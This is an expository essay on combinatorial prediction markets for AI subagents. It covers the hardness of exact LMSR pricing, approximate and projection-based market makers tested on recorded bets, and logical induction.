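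Logical links between claims create a counting problem even before anyone trades. Suppose claim A excludes B, and B excludes C. Five combinations remain possible: none of them is true, only A, only B, only C, or both A and C. If the market opens with equal prices on those five, A and C cost 0.4 each and B costs 0.2. With a hundred claims and many overlapping exclusions, setting the opening prices this way requires counting all the consistent combinations. An internal market for subagents would need many links like these.

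### What #P-hard means

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions about whether a solution exists, where any proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring countries match. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many of these colourings exist.

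A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, because a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero. Counting can also be much harder. For the problem in the next proof, a computer can quickly find a solution if there is one, but counting all of them is #P-hard.

Chen and colleagues prove that pricing is #P-hard by showing how to use LMSR prices to solve counting problems already known to be #P-hard.

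### Counting with bets on "A or B"

The problem called 2-SAT starts with a list of clauses, each of the form "X or Y", where X and Y are events or their negations. A solution says which events happen in such a way that every clause is true. With N events and k clauses, someone with access to exact LMSR prices could count the solutions as follows:

1. Open a market on all 2^N outcomes, each with a weight of 1.
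2. For each clause in turn, note its price p, buy b ln(2^N) shares of it and note the new price p′. The purchase multiplies the weight of every outcome that satisfies the clause by 2^N.
3. After each purchase, work out the new total weight W′ from the old total W. The outcomes that satisfy the clause weighed pW before the purchase and weigh 2^N pW after it. Since they now make up a share p′ of the total, W′ = 2^N W p/p′.
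4. After the last purchase, divide the total by 2^(kN) and round down.

The last step works because an outcome that satisfies every clause has a final weight of exactly 2^(kN). Any other outcome misses at least one multiplication, so its weight is at most 2^((k−1)N). If the formula has a solution, there are fewer than 2^N of these other outcomes, so their total weight is less than that of a single solution, and rounding down removes their contribution.

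With two events, each purchase is for b ln 4 shares and multiplies weights by 4. The table shows the effect of the single clause "A or B", and then of a second clause, "not A or not B".

| Outcome | Starting weight | After buying "A or B" | After also buying "not A or not B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Only A | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Only B | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 13 | 40 |

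The first purchase raises the price of "A or B" from 3/4 to 12/13. Those two prices give a total weight of 4 × 4 × (3/4)/(12/13) = 13. Dividing 13 by 4 gives 3.25, which rounds down to 3, the number of outcomes that satisfy "A or B". With both clauses, the division is 40/16 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2, the number of outcomes that satisfy both.

The published argument fails in one special case, when every outcome violates exactly one clause. This happens if we add the clauses "A or not B" and "not A or B", for four clauses in total. Each outcome then has weight 4³ = 64, the weights sum to 256 = 4⁴, and the method gives a count of one solution when there are none. Buying b ln(2^(N+1)) shares of each clause instead fixes this, so the theorem still holds.

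The procedure needs only two prices per clause, so a market maker that could always calculate exact prices in polynomial time could also count 2-SAT solutions in polynomial time. The payment for a trade is just as hard to calculate, because it equals b times the logarithm of the ratio of the new total weight to the old. Bets on "A and B" are no easier, since buying "A and B" changes prices in the same way as selling "not A or not B".

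### Counting with bets on rankings

Chen and colleagues prove two similar theorems for markets on the final ranking of n candidates. Such a market has n! possible outcomes, or about 3.6 million for ten candidates.

In one of these markets, traders bet that a certain candidate will finish in a certain position. If some candidates cannot finish in some positions, we can count the rankings that are still possible by making a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each position. An entry is 1 if the candidate can finish in that position and 0 if not. The number of possible rankings is the table's permanent, which we get by multiplying together the entries each ranking uses and adding up these products over all rankings. Computing the permanent is #P-hard.

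The permanent can be found from prices by setting M = n! + 1 and buying enough shares of each pair to multiply the weight of every ranking that contains it by M + 1 if the pair is allowed and by M if it is forbidden. The weight of a ranking with only allowed pairs then leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by M, and the weight of any other ranking leaves 0. Because the number of rankings with only allowed pairs is less than M, the remainder of the total weight equals that number, which is the permanent.

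Suppose Ann can finish first or second but Bob can only finish second. With M = 3, the allowed ranking (Ann first, Bob second) has weight 4 × 4 = 16, and the reverse ranking has weight 3 × 4 = 12. The total is 28, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. For n candidates, Chen and colleagues recover the total from prices in n − 1 markets, each with one fewer candidate and one fewer position than the last.

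The other ranking market takes bets that one candidate will beat another. Here the hard problem is to count the linear extensions of a partial order. A partial order is a set of comparisons that may leave some candidates unranked against each other, and its linear extensions are the full rankings that agree with it. The proof follows the same steps as the 2-SAT proof, with purchases of b ln(n!) shares. For example, with three candidates and the single comparison "A beats B", the three rankings that place A above B each have a weight of 6, and the other three each have a weight of 1. The total is 21, and 21/6 rounds down to 3, the number of linear extensions.

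### Matching traders is sometimes easier

An auctioneer that only matches willing buyers and sellers can avoid this difficulty for some bets. It must collect enough money to cover its largest possible payout, so it only needs to find the outcome with that payout, whereas the LMSR requires a sum over all outcomes.

When bets are on which horse finishes in which position, the ranking with the largest total payout is easy to find. *Parimutuel Betting on Permutations*, by Agrawal, Wang and Ye (2008), treats this as a problem of assigning horses to positions, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. With 20 horses there are about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings, but the calculation uses only the 400 pairs of horse and position, and it also produces a consistent price for each pair.

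| Bet | Matching willing traders | Exact LMSR prices |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate finishes in a certain position | Polynomial, if the auctioneer can fill part of an order | #P-hard |
| One candidate beats another | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| At least one of several events happens, or a single event does not | Polynomial | #P-hard |

NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP. The entries on matching come from earlier studies that Chen and colleagues cite. The 2-SAT proof applies to the bottom row because counting solutions remains #P-hard even when no clause contains a negation. Matching is also hard when traders can bet on any logical combination of events.

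Small changes to the rules can make matching hard. In the mechanism that Agrawal and colleagues recommend, a trader chooses several candidate-position pairs and receives 1 for each correct pair. If the trader instead receives a single payment of 1 when at least one pair is correct, the auctioneer's problem is NP-hard even when every bet names only two pairs.

Matching also brings back the problem that a lone informed subagent may find nobody to trade with. In the auction that Agrawal and colleagues study, traders also learn only when the market closes whether their orders were accepted, so they cannot respond to one another's trades.

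### Approximate prices

The three proofs rely on extremely precise prices, so they leave open whether prices to the nearest cent would be easier to find. They are easier to find for bets on positions, because the price is a ratio of permanents of tables with no negative entries, and randomised algorithms can estimate such permanents to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time.

For bets on "A or B", even modestly accurate prices can be too hard to compute. Suppose traders buy the same large number of shares of every clause in a list, so that almost all the probability falls on the outcomes that satisfy the most clauses. The sum of the clauses' prices is the expected number of true clauses, so it is close to the maximum number that any outcome can satisfy. In the four-clause example above, each clause ends at 0.75 and the prices sum to 3. Finding that maximum is an NP-hard problem called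 MAX-2-SAT. If the list has k clauses and each price is off by less than 1/(4k), rounding the sum of the prices to the nearest whole number gives the maximum. For 100 clauses, that error limit is a quarter of a cent.

Approximating prices can also push the sponsor's loss past its limit. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing*, by Chen and colleagues, warns that traders may exploit pricing errors and cause a large or even infinite loss. Even a one-cent inconsistency between prices creates an arbitrage that a trader can repeat for as long as the error lasts. An approximate market maker therefore has to keep its prices consistent with one another as well as close to the exact prices.

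The 2008 paper includes one method that does this for bets on positions. It stores a table of n² prices. After a small purchase, it multiplies the affected prices by e^(s/b), then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1 again. Any such table is coherent, because some distribution over rankings can produce it. Chen and colleagues show that the method's maximum loss approaches bn ln n as it splits trades into ever smaller steps. For ten candidates and b = 100, that is 2,303, compared with 1,510 for an exact LMSR. But with steps of any fixed size, the guaranteed limit on the loss keeps growing as people trade.

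This method's prices can be far from the LMSR's. With two candidates and b = 100, buying 139 shares of "Ann finishes first" raises the price from 0.5 to 0.8 under an exact LMSR, but only to 0.67 under this method. So for bets on positions, it is easy to produce coherent prices but hard to find the ones given by the LMSR formula.

### The assumption behind the theorems

A #P-hardness proof rules out a fast algorithm only if #P has none. Researchers still do not know whether that is true, as Lance Fortnow, a co-author of the 2008 paper, explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A fast algorithm for #P would prove that P = NP, meaning that any solution that is quick to check is also quick to find. Most experts doubt this. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

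In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related result that needs no such assumption. Both showed that computing the permanent with an algebraic circuit, which can only add and multiply, takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial. The total weight in the market on positions is a permanent, so no market maker can compute it quickly by only adding and multiplying weights. Ordinary programs can also use other operations, such as the remainders in the proof about Ann and Bob, so the result does not settle whether one of them could set exact prices quickly.

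A discovery from October 2026 slightly weakens the case that exact prices are too hard to compute. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm that counts the solutions of 2-SAT and similar formulas in time that grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of events, n. Its running time is mainly 2 raised to an unknown constant multiple of n ln ln n/√(ln n). If that constant is taken to be 1, the exponent is 0.69n for 50 events and still 0.71n for a million. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the standard method for finding solutions in practice.

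### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The theorems rule out a fast method that can price every possible set of holdings, assuming #P problems have no fast solution. Many particular markets are still easy to price. If 50 claims form a chain in which each excludes only the next, we can count the consistent combinations by keeping two running totals along the chain, one for combinations in which the latest claim is true and one for those in which it is false. This takes about 50 additions and gives 32,951,280,099 combinations. The first claim is true in about 38% of them, so it should open at 0.38. Chen and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method for exact LMSR prices in knockout tournaments, where traders bet on how far each team will get.

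Fortnow makes a similar point about NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that P ≠ NP could be true while existing software works well on the problems people care about. *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) adds that people now rarely meet an NP-complete problem they can't solve unless they look for one. This is encouraging, but it is mostly evidence about finding one solution, and computing LMSR prices requires counting all of them.

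The purchases in the 2-SAT proof are also extreme. With 50 events and b = 100, buying the first clause takes 3,466 shares and costs 3,437, so the buyer risks 3,437 to gain 29. Such a purchase makes sense only for a trader who is more than 99% sure, and small budgets would rule it out. But subagents could well be that sure of a logical link, such as one claim implying another. "A implies B" is the clause "not A or B", so a market where subagents bet on many such links could end up with the kind of holdings the proof uses. How hard an internal market is to price probably depends most on how densely its claims are connected.

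### Why better traders do not solve the problem

More capable subagents may bring better information, but they don't make the market maker's calculation easier. The LMSR price depends only on the starting distribution and the shares sold so far, regardless of who bought them or why. More capable subagents may even make the calculation harder, because they can find and bet on more connections between events. They are also better at spotting errors in approximate prices and profiting from them.

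A designer could instead leave part of the work to traders. Chen and colleagues mention a proposal by Hanson to run several market makers on overlapping groups of events and let traders bring the market makers' prices into line through arbitrage. But the system's probabilities remain incoherent until traders find every inconsistency, which can itself be a hard problem. The sponsor also pays for each correction, so some of its subsidy goes to traders who are good at logic but know nothing new about the events.

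A market maker also can't rely on asking a powerful model for the price. A proposed solution to a problem in NP is easy to check, but a count of all the solutions, given without proof, is hard to check. Interactive proofs, in which a weak computer checks a stronger one's answer through a series of questions, can make that check fast. However, the stronger computer still has to count the solutions, and if #P problems have no fast algorithm, no model can do that quickly in every case.

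## Approximate market makers tested on recorded bets

No market maker can quickly quote exact LMSR prices for every combination of bets, unless the counting problems behind the hardness theorems turn out to be easy. A practical market maker must therefore refuse some bets, quote coherent prices that differ from the LMSR's, or let prices contradict each other for a while and repair them later. Researchers have built market makers of all these kinds and tested some of them by replaying recorded bets, mostly from a basketball tournament and a betting exchange.

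### Bets on a single number

*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) describes the usual target for a large market, which is that the time for a quote or trade should grow only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. This is possible in markets on a single number, such as a company's profit, where each security pays 1 if the number falls within a stated interval. Dudík and Pennock (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, arrange the intervals in a balanced binary tree, where each branch splits a range into two smaller ones. Because the LMSR is modular, the market maker can handle a trade by updating only the branches that lead to the ends of the interval. The prices are exactly those of an ordinary LMSR, and with a million intervals, each path has about 20 branches.

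*Low-Crossing Spanning Paths via Quasi-Uniform Sampling and their Applications* (2026) applies a related idea to other families of bets. It looks for an ordering of the outcomes in which each permitted bet covers only a few intervals. The ordering still has to include every outcome, so the method is a poor fit for a space of 2^50 outcomes.

### Bets that fit a network

Subagents' claims are more likely to concern many separate events. A Bayesian network can store a distribution over many events compactly by recording only which events directly influence which others, and how strongly. Suppose each day's weather depends only on the weather of the day before. A network for 50 days needs 99 numbers: the chance of rain on the first day, and the chances of rain after a wet day and after a dry day for each later day. Listing the probability of every possible sequence of wet and dry days would take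 about 10^15 numbers.

The network is useful only if trades preserve its structure, and some trades don't. Suppose a market on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday starts with independent, even chances of rain, and a trader buys b ln 4 shares of "rain on both Monday and Wednesday". The purchase quadruples the weight of every outcome in which both days are wet. Whatever Tuesday's weather, the chance of rain on Wednesday is now 80% after a wet Monday and 50% after a dry one. A network that links only neighbouring days cannot represent this dependence.

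Pennock and Xia (2011), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, show that a bet preserves the network if, for every event, the outcomes of its direct neighbours are enough to determine whether changing that event's outcome would change the payment. "Rain on both Monday and Tuesday" passes, but "Rain on both Monday and Wednesday" fails because Monday's weather affects the payment only if Wednesday is wet, and the two days are not neighbours. The proof treats a purchase as a logarithmic pool of the current prices and a second distribution that favours the outcomes in which the bet pays. If both distributions fit the network, the pooled distribution does too.

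The theorem applies to networks in which any two direct causes of the same event are also linked to each other. Without that link, even the simplest bets can create a dependence that the network can't represent. For example, if heavy rain and a faulty dam are independent causes of a flood, buying "flood" makes them dependent. Checking whether a complicated bet fits a network can also be very hard (the problem is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution). But a bet always fits if all the events it mentions are directly linked to one another.

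This result explains why an earlier market for knockout tournaments, designed by Chen, Goel and Pennock, could quote exact prices. Its network links each game to the next game its winner plays. Traders can bet on who wins a single game, or on who wins a game and the one after it. With 64 teams, the market uses 63 linked games instead of listing 2^63 outcomes. It can't accept a bet like "Duke wins more games than Cornell", because that depends on games far apart in the network. For such bets, Pennock and Xia suggest updating the prices with the closest distribution that fits the network. Finding that distribution can require solving another counting problem, and they did not test the idea.

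### Junction trees and traders' budgets

In a more tangled network, software usually groups related events into overlapping clusters and joins the clusters into a tree, called a junction tree. The joint distribution is then the product of the clusters' distributions divided by the distributions of the overlaps. For three days of weather, this gives

P(Mon, Tue, Wed) = P(Mon, Tue) × P(Tue, Wed) / P(Tue).

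A trade changes the table for one cluster, which then passes the new probability of the shared event to its neighbours. Suppose a bet on the first cluster raises Tuesday's chance of rain from 38% to 50%. If rain on Wednesday has a 60% chance after a wet Tuesday and a 20% chance after a dry one, Wednesday's overall chance of rain rises from 35% to 40%.

The market maker must also make sure that traders can cover their losses. Each trader's wealth depends on the outcome, so checking a single trade could mean looking through 2^50 possible levels of wealth. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, avoid this search by working with e^(wealth/b) instead of wealth. A trade that moves the probability of an outcome from p to p′ adds b ln(p′/p) to the trader's wealth in that outcome, so it multiplies e^(wealth/b) by p′/p, the same factor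 by which the probability changes. A trader's wealth therefore splits into the same clusters as the prices if the trader starts with a fixed sum and makes only safe bets.

For example, suppose a subagent raises the chance of a wet Tuesday after a wet Monday from 50% to 80%. In both the price table and the subagent's own wealth table, the trade multiplies the entry for two wet days by 1.6 and the entry for a wet Monday and dry Tuesday by 0.4. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) shows that the market maker can then find the subagent's worst outcome by passing minimum values from cluster to cluster, much as it passes probabilities.

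This check frees money that a simpler market would lock up. Laskey and colleagues describe a trader who has $10, spends $7 on a security that pays $10 if A happens, and spends $3 on one that pays $10 if it doesn't. The trader is certain to get $10 back, but a simple market would block any further bets until A is settled. Subagents with small budgets and many related bets would often run into this problem.

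When events have few direct links, the network can need far fewer probabilities than the full distribution. For 18 related questions from SciCast, a public science-forecasting market, it needs about 1,500 instead of more than 200 billion. Laskey and colleagues' method supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000. But the computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, and a cluster of 40 yes-or-no events has about a trillion combinations. SciCast let traders add links between questions but required larger bets for links that needed more computation. An internal market could charge subagents in a similar way.

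### A table of prices for rankings

A market maker can also store a summary that many distributions share. One example is the table in the 2008 paper by Chen and colleagues, which holds a price for each candidate in each position. They adapted it from an online-learning algorithm by Helmbold and Warmuth. The repeated rescaling of the table's rows and columns is called Sinkhorn balancing.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl each start with a price of 1/3 in every position, and a trader buys b ln 4 shares of "Ann finishes first". The purchase multiplies that price by 4, to 1.33. Rescaling the rows and then the columns reduces it to 0.50, but Ann's row now sums to 0.9. A second round of rescaling brings the price to 0.54, where it settles. The exact LMSR price would be 0.67.

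With very small steps, this method has the same maximum loss as n separate markets, one for each position. Separate markets could price Ann at 0.7 to finish first and 0.7 to finish second, which the balanced table rules out. Larger steps raise the loss limit by roughly 2εnQ/b, where ε is the step size and Q is the total number of shares traded. With ten candidates, b = 100, steps of 0.01 and 100,000 shares, the limit rises by about 200 from 2,303, and the market maker has to rebalance the table ten million times.

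### Repairing prices with linear constraints

The remaining designs accept more kinds of bets and let contradictions appear, then repair them. In 2012, Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock proposed a market maker that runs a separate LMSR for each group of exclusive outcomes and keeps a list of linear constraints that coherent prices must satisfy, such as that the prices of two exclusive events cannot sum to more than 1. Whenever trading breaks a constraint, the market maker makes the arbitrage trade that restores it. It keeps the profit, so the repair can only reduce its maximum loss. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing*, by Chen and colleagues, reports that the PredictWise election market and Microsoft's prediction service used this method.

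It is fast, but it catches only the contradictions that its constraints describe. Suppose A, B and C exclude one another, and the list contains a constraint for each pair, requiring the two prices to sum to at most 1. If all three prices are 0.5, they satisfy every constraint but sum to 1.5, even though at most one of the events can happen. With b = 100, a trader who lowers all three prices to 1/3 is guaranteed a profit of at least 17. Adding the constraint that all three prices sum to at most 1 would fix this example, but for many kinds of bet someone has to work out suitable constraints by hand.

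*Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) gives such a constraint for comparisons between teams. If Duke wins at most three games, then either Duke wins fewer games than Cornell or Cornell also wins at most three. The price of the first claim therefore cannot exceed the sum of the prices of the other two.

### Projection and the largest guaranteed profit

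Kroer and colleagues remove the remaining contradictions by projection, which replaces incoherent prices with the nearest coherent ones. They measure distance by D(μ), the highest expected profit that a trader with beliefs μ could make at the current prices. In a set of separate LMSRs, D(μ) is b times the sum of μᵢ ln(μᵢ/pᵢ) over every outcome in every market, where pᵢ is the current price. It is zero when the prices match the beliefs. The projection μ* is the coherent list of prices for which D is smallest.

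Kroer and colleagues prove that D(μ*) is also the largest profit that any trader can guarantee. The argument has two parts:

- No trade can guarantee more than D(μ*). A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the trade's average profit under any distribution over the outcomes. Under the distribution that produces μ*, no trade has an average profit above D(μ*), by the definition of D.
- The trade that moves the prices to μ* guarantees this amount. As μ moves from μ* towards an outcome, D changes at a rate equal to what the trade's securities pay in that outcome minus their average payment under μ*. If some outcome paid less than the average, a small move towards it would reduce D, and μ* would not be the nearest coherent point. The securities therefore pay at least their average in every outcome, and the profit is always at least D(μ*).

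In the 2010 US college basketball tournament, Duke and Cornell would have met in the fifth round if both had won their first four games, so at most one of them could win five or more. Suppose separate LMSRs price "at least five wins" at 0.6 for each team. The two prices can sum to at most 1, and by symmetry the projection is 0.5 for each. The guaranteed profit is

2b[0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4)] = b ln(25/24) ≈ 0.04b.

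With b = 100, the trade sells 40.5 shares of each security and collects 44.6 in total.

| Outcome | Payment on the shares sold | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Duke wins at least five games | 40.5 | 4.1 |
| Cornell wins at least five games | 40.5 | 4.1 |
| Neither does | 0 | 44.6 |

The market maker can make this trade itself and keep the 4.1. Otherwise, a trader could earn it by noticing the contradiction, without knowing anything about basketball.

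Projection still doesn't combine evidence properly. In the earlier example, where one subagent gives the Republican 0.6 and another gives the Democrat 0.9, projection from separate LMSRs averages their log-odds. That puts the Democrat at 0.71 instead of the 0.86 that independent evidence would justify.

### Finding the nearest coherent prices

The coherent set can have too many faces to list, but its corners are simply the possible outcomes, each written as a list of 0s and 1s that shows which securities pay. A few rules can describe all these lists. For Duke and Cornell, the rules are that each team finishes with exactly one number of wins and that at most one team wins five or six games. An integer-program solver can then search for the best list that obeys the rules. Kroer and colleagues use one inside the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method:

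1. Take a few possible outcomes and find the weighted average of them that is nearest to the current prices.
2. Work out the trade that would move the market to that point, and ask the solver for the outcome in which this trade pays least.
3. Add that outcome to the collection and repeat until the trade guarantees a chosen fraction of the largest possible profit.

An LMSR price reaches 0 or 1 only after an infinite number of purchases, so the algorithm starts with a slightly shrunken version of the coherent set and expands it as needed.

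Projection can be feasible when exact LMSR pricing is not, because the solver only has to find one worst outcome, not count them all. The search is still NP-hard and may take too long, but the market maker can interrupt it at any time without raising its maximum loss. Interrupting it early may leave the prices incoherent, and new trades can make them incoherent again after a successful repair. Even fully repaired prices may differ from those of a single LMSR over the whole outcome space.

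### The 2010 basketball test

Kroer and colleagues tested projection on bets from Predictalot, a play-money market that Yahoo ran for the same tournament. The 64 teams played 63 games, so there were 2^63 possible outcomes. Predictalot's own software estimated prices by random sampling, and the estimates became unstable as the tournament went on. To prevent simple arbitrage, it used separate samples to set the quoted price and the price it charged, so some people paid significantly more or less than they expected.

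The researchers describe their data as about 88,000 trades in 5,000 securities, although their detailed breakdown lists 63,689 bets, or 68% of those placed. They replayed the bets through independent LMSRs, the linear-constraint method, and that method combined with projection. They measured accuracy by log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability each market gave to what happened. The table shows the median improvement from adding projection to linear constraints.

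| Period | Results of teams and games | Bets that people bought |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tournament | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| After the first 16 games | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| After the first successful projection | 38% | 9% |

The bottom row uses runs where each trader had a budget of 10, while the other rows cover budgets from 0.1 to 1,000. The percentages are large partly because the baseline shrinks as games finish and log likelihood approaches zero, its perfect score.

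Projection also succeeded only after 45 of the tournament's games were over. Kroer and colleagues gave each attempt 30 minutes on a standard workstation, and no earlier attempt finished in that time. The 18 remaining games had only 2^18, or 262,144, possible results, few enough for a computer to list them all. The test therefore shows that repairing contradictions improved these forecasts, but not that projection can handle a huge outcome space.

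Before each projection, the solver checks which securities the finished games have already decided. This check worked from the start and was fast even for the largest problems. Fixing those securities' prices at 0 or 1 sometimes improved accuracy without a full projection. Kroer and colleagues expect better hardware and longer time limits to make projection possible earlier, but 30 minutes per projection would still be slow for subagents that trade every few seconds.

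The replay also depended on assumed details. The records include the price each bettor paid but not the highest price they would have accepted, so the researchers drew each bettor's limit at random between the price paid and 1. They gave every bet the same budget, reconstructed the opening prices from early bets, and assumed that each game ended 100 minutes after it began. Three sets of random limits produced very similar results, but all three relied on the same assumptions.

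A replay can't show how traders would have reacted to the new prices, because they chose their recorded bets in response to Yahoo's prices. With coherent prices, some might have learned from a change in a related market, and others might have stopped betting because the easy profits were gone. Someone might have exploited the contradictions that remained during the first 45 games. Subagents in an internal market could react in all of these ways.

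### Learning how events are connected

Two market makers from 2026 try to learn the connections between events from trades. Both are designed for parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen. On the US exchange Kalshi, outside firms quote prices for parlays on request, and these quotes can contradict one another. Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) found in *ParlayMarket* that the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 11.89 cents for combinations, against 5.12 cents for single events.

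ParlayMarket stores one number for each event and one for each pair of events, so fifty events require 1,275 numbers. These define an Ising model, the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the probability of each event and of each pair. After every trade, the market maker adjusts the numbers to reduce the gap between its price and the price the trader's bet implies. A bet on one parlay can therefore change the prices of many others. Rana and colleagues prove that if traders know the true probabilities, prices approach those of the best Ising model. They also report good results from a replay of Kalshi data.

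A model of pairs can miss connections among three or more events. Suppose either none or exactly two of three events will happen, with all four possibilities equally likely. Every pair of events then looks independent, so the model gives a probability of 1/8 to all three happening, even though they can't all happen. Prices computed exactly from the model would be coherent, but ParlayMarket uses belief propagation, which is generally only approximate when the connections form loops. The learning rule also treats traders' bets as evidence about the truth, so if ten subagents share a mistake, the model will learn it.

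Rana and colleagues show that the expected loss grows with the square of the number of events. They also argue that no market maker can do better in the worst case, but a joint LMSR does, since it never loses more than nb ln 2 on n yes-or-no events. Their argument adds a separate loss for each pair, while the joint LMSR pays only once for information that several pairs share. The drawback of the joint LMSR is the amount of computation it requires.

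*LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) starts from the observation that people mostly bet on small combinations. In basketball parlays on Kalshi, 95.7% of trades combined just two events. Its market maker keeps a separate LMSR for each combination and builds each one on the prices of the smaller combinations inside it. A quote on m events takes about 4^m steps, regardless of how many events the whole market covers. That is 16 steps for two events, about 65,000 for eight and more than a trillion for 20. Across all of Kalshi's categories, about 5% of parlay trades in one week combined more than 20 events.

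Moshrefi and colleagues replayed parlays from 83 professional basketball games, leaving out the few parlays with more than eight events. Independent LMSRs lost $174,050 on the parlays, while LOPMM gained $31. The comparison probably overstates LOPMM's advantage. Each recorded trade shows only one price, so the researchers filled in the rest of the trader's beliefs by treating the events as independent apart from that price. LOPMM also treats a pair of events as independent until someone bets on the pair, whereas the independent LMSRs started with no information about any combination.

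LOPMM's prices can also contradict each other. Suppose A and B each have a price of 0.5, and a trader sets the joint probabilities to 0.45 for both events, 0.45 for neither and 0.05 for each alone. Another trader then raises the price of B to 0.8. Under LOPMM's rules, the price of "A and B" rises to 0.72, but the price of A stays at 0.5. A is true whenever "A and B" is, so its price should be at least 0.72.

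The loss guarantees for LOPMM assume that traders are honest and well informed. Moshrefi and colleagues warn that strategic traders might find a cycle of individually valid trades that repeatedly takes money from the market maker. Replaying the recorded bets could not reveal this weakness, because the original bettors were trading on Kalshi and had no reason to look for such a cycle.

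## Logical induction: coherence enforced by a population of traders

Logical induction relies on traders to remove contradictions in prices by profiting from them, although such traders are a danger to an approximate market maker. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market whose traders are simulated programs, each searching for a particular kind of mistake. The market sets its prices so that no program in a very large class can make unlimited money. The paper proves that such prices become coherent in the long run, even for infinitely many claims whose logical links nobody has worked out in advance. However, this may take too long to be practical.

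### Logical uncertainty

No real agent can meet the standard of coherence in de Finetti's theorem. For example, arithmetic determines whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of this claim as of 1 + 1 = 2 if it is true, and to give it a credence of 0 if it is false. A credence of 10% is therefore incoherent, though it may be a sensible estimate for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

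Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things an agent already knows. More thinking can remove it, unlike uncertainty about how an unseen coin landed. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with pointing out how demanding the usual betting argument is. To make a sure profit from an agent, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent has missed.

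Subagents would often be in this position. Coherence is well defined for fifty linked claims, but checking whether a list of prices is coherent can take more computation than the system has. A realistic standard has to let an agent be incoherent for a while and require it to become more coherent as it computes.

### When a trader exploits the market

Each day, the market quotes a price between 0 and 1 for every claim. A program called the deductive process publishes a growing list of established claims. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The goal is for the market to price claims sensibly before the deductive process reaches them.

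A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy gives the number of shares of each claim to buy or sell, as a function of all the prices so far, including that day's. The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in an order. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

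Some claims never pay out because the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Logical induction therefore values a trader's holdings under every way of labelling the claims true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the deductive process's list by a given day. Each labelling gives a total value for the trader's cash and shares, and these totals are the trader's plausible net worths on that day.

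A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, over all days and labellings, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

The simplest trader compares a claim with its negation. Suppose a share of each costs 0.4 every day. Buying one of each costs 0.8, and the pair is worth 1 under every labelling, even if nobody ever proves either claim. The trader gains 0.2 a day without risk, so prices that stay at this level for ever violate the criterion.

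Without knowing in advance that the prices will stay there, the trader can buy 1 − p − q shares of each claim whenever the two prices p and q sum to less than 1, and do nothing otherwise. It earns (1 − p − q)² on each day it trades, or 0.04 when both prices are 0.4, and it never loses. In a logical inductor, the sum of these squares over all days must therefore be finite. The prices could still stay at 0.4 for a million days, because the trader's total profit would be 40,000, which is finite.

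Other traders can profit when a link between claims is proved later. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with two claims where the axioms prove that at least one is true but can never settle which. A trader buys ten shares of one at 0.20 and ten of the other at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once the deductive process proves the link, the shares are worth at least 10 under every remaining labelling. The trader has made at least 5, even though no one has learned which claim is true.

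### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor. It works in four steps:

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a program fails to produce a valid strategy in time, it makes no trade that day. This list includes every efficiently computable trader, and trader number k joins the market on day k.
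2. Cap their losses. For every whole number B, the algorithm makes a copy of each trader that can lose at most B. If a copy has only 2 left under some plausible labelling and its next trade would lose 4 there, the algorithm halves the trade.
3. Combine the copies into one trading firm. The copy of trader k with budget B has its trades multiplied by 1/2^(k+B).
4. Each day, find prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever is true.

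The weights in the third step limit the firm's total loss to 2. If any trader exploits the market, a copy of that trader with a large enough budget does too. That copy's profit grows without limit while all the other copies together lose at most 2, so the firm also exploits the market. The algorithm therefore only has to protect the market from the firm to protect it from every trader.

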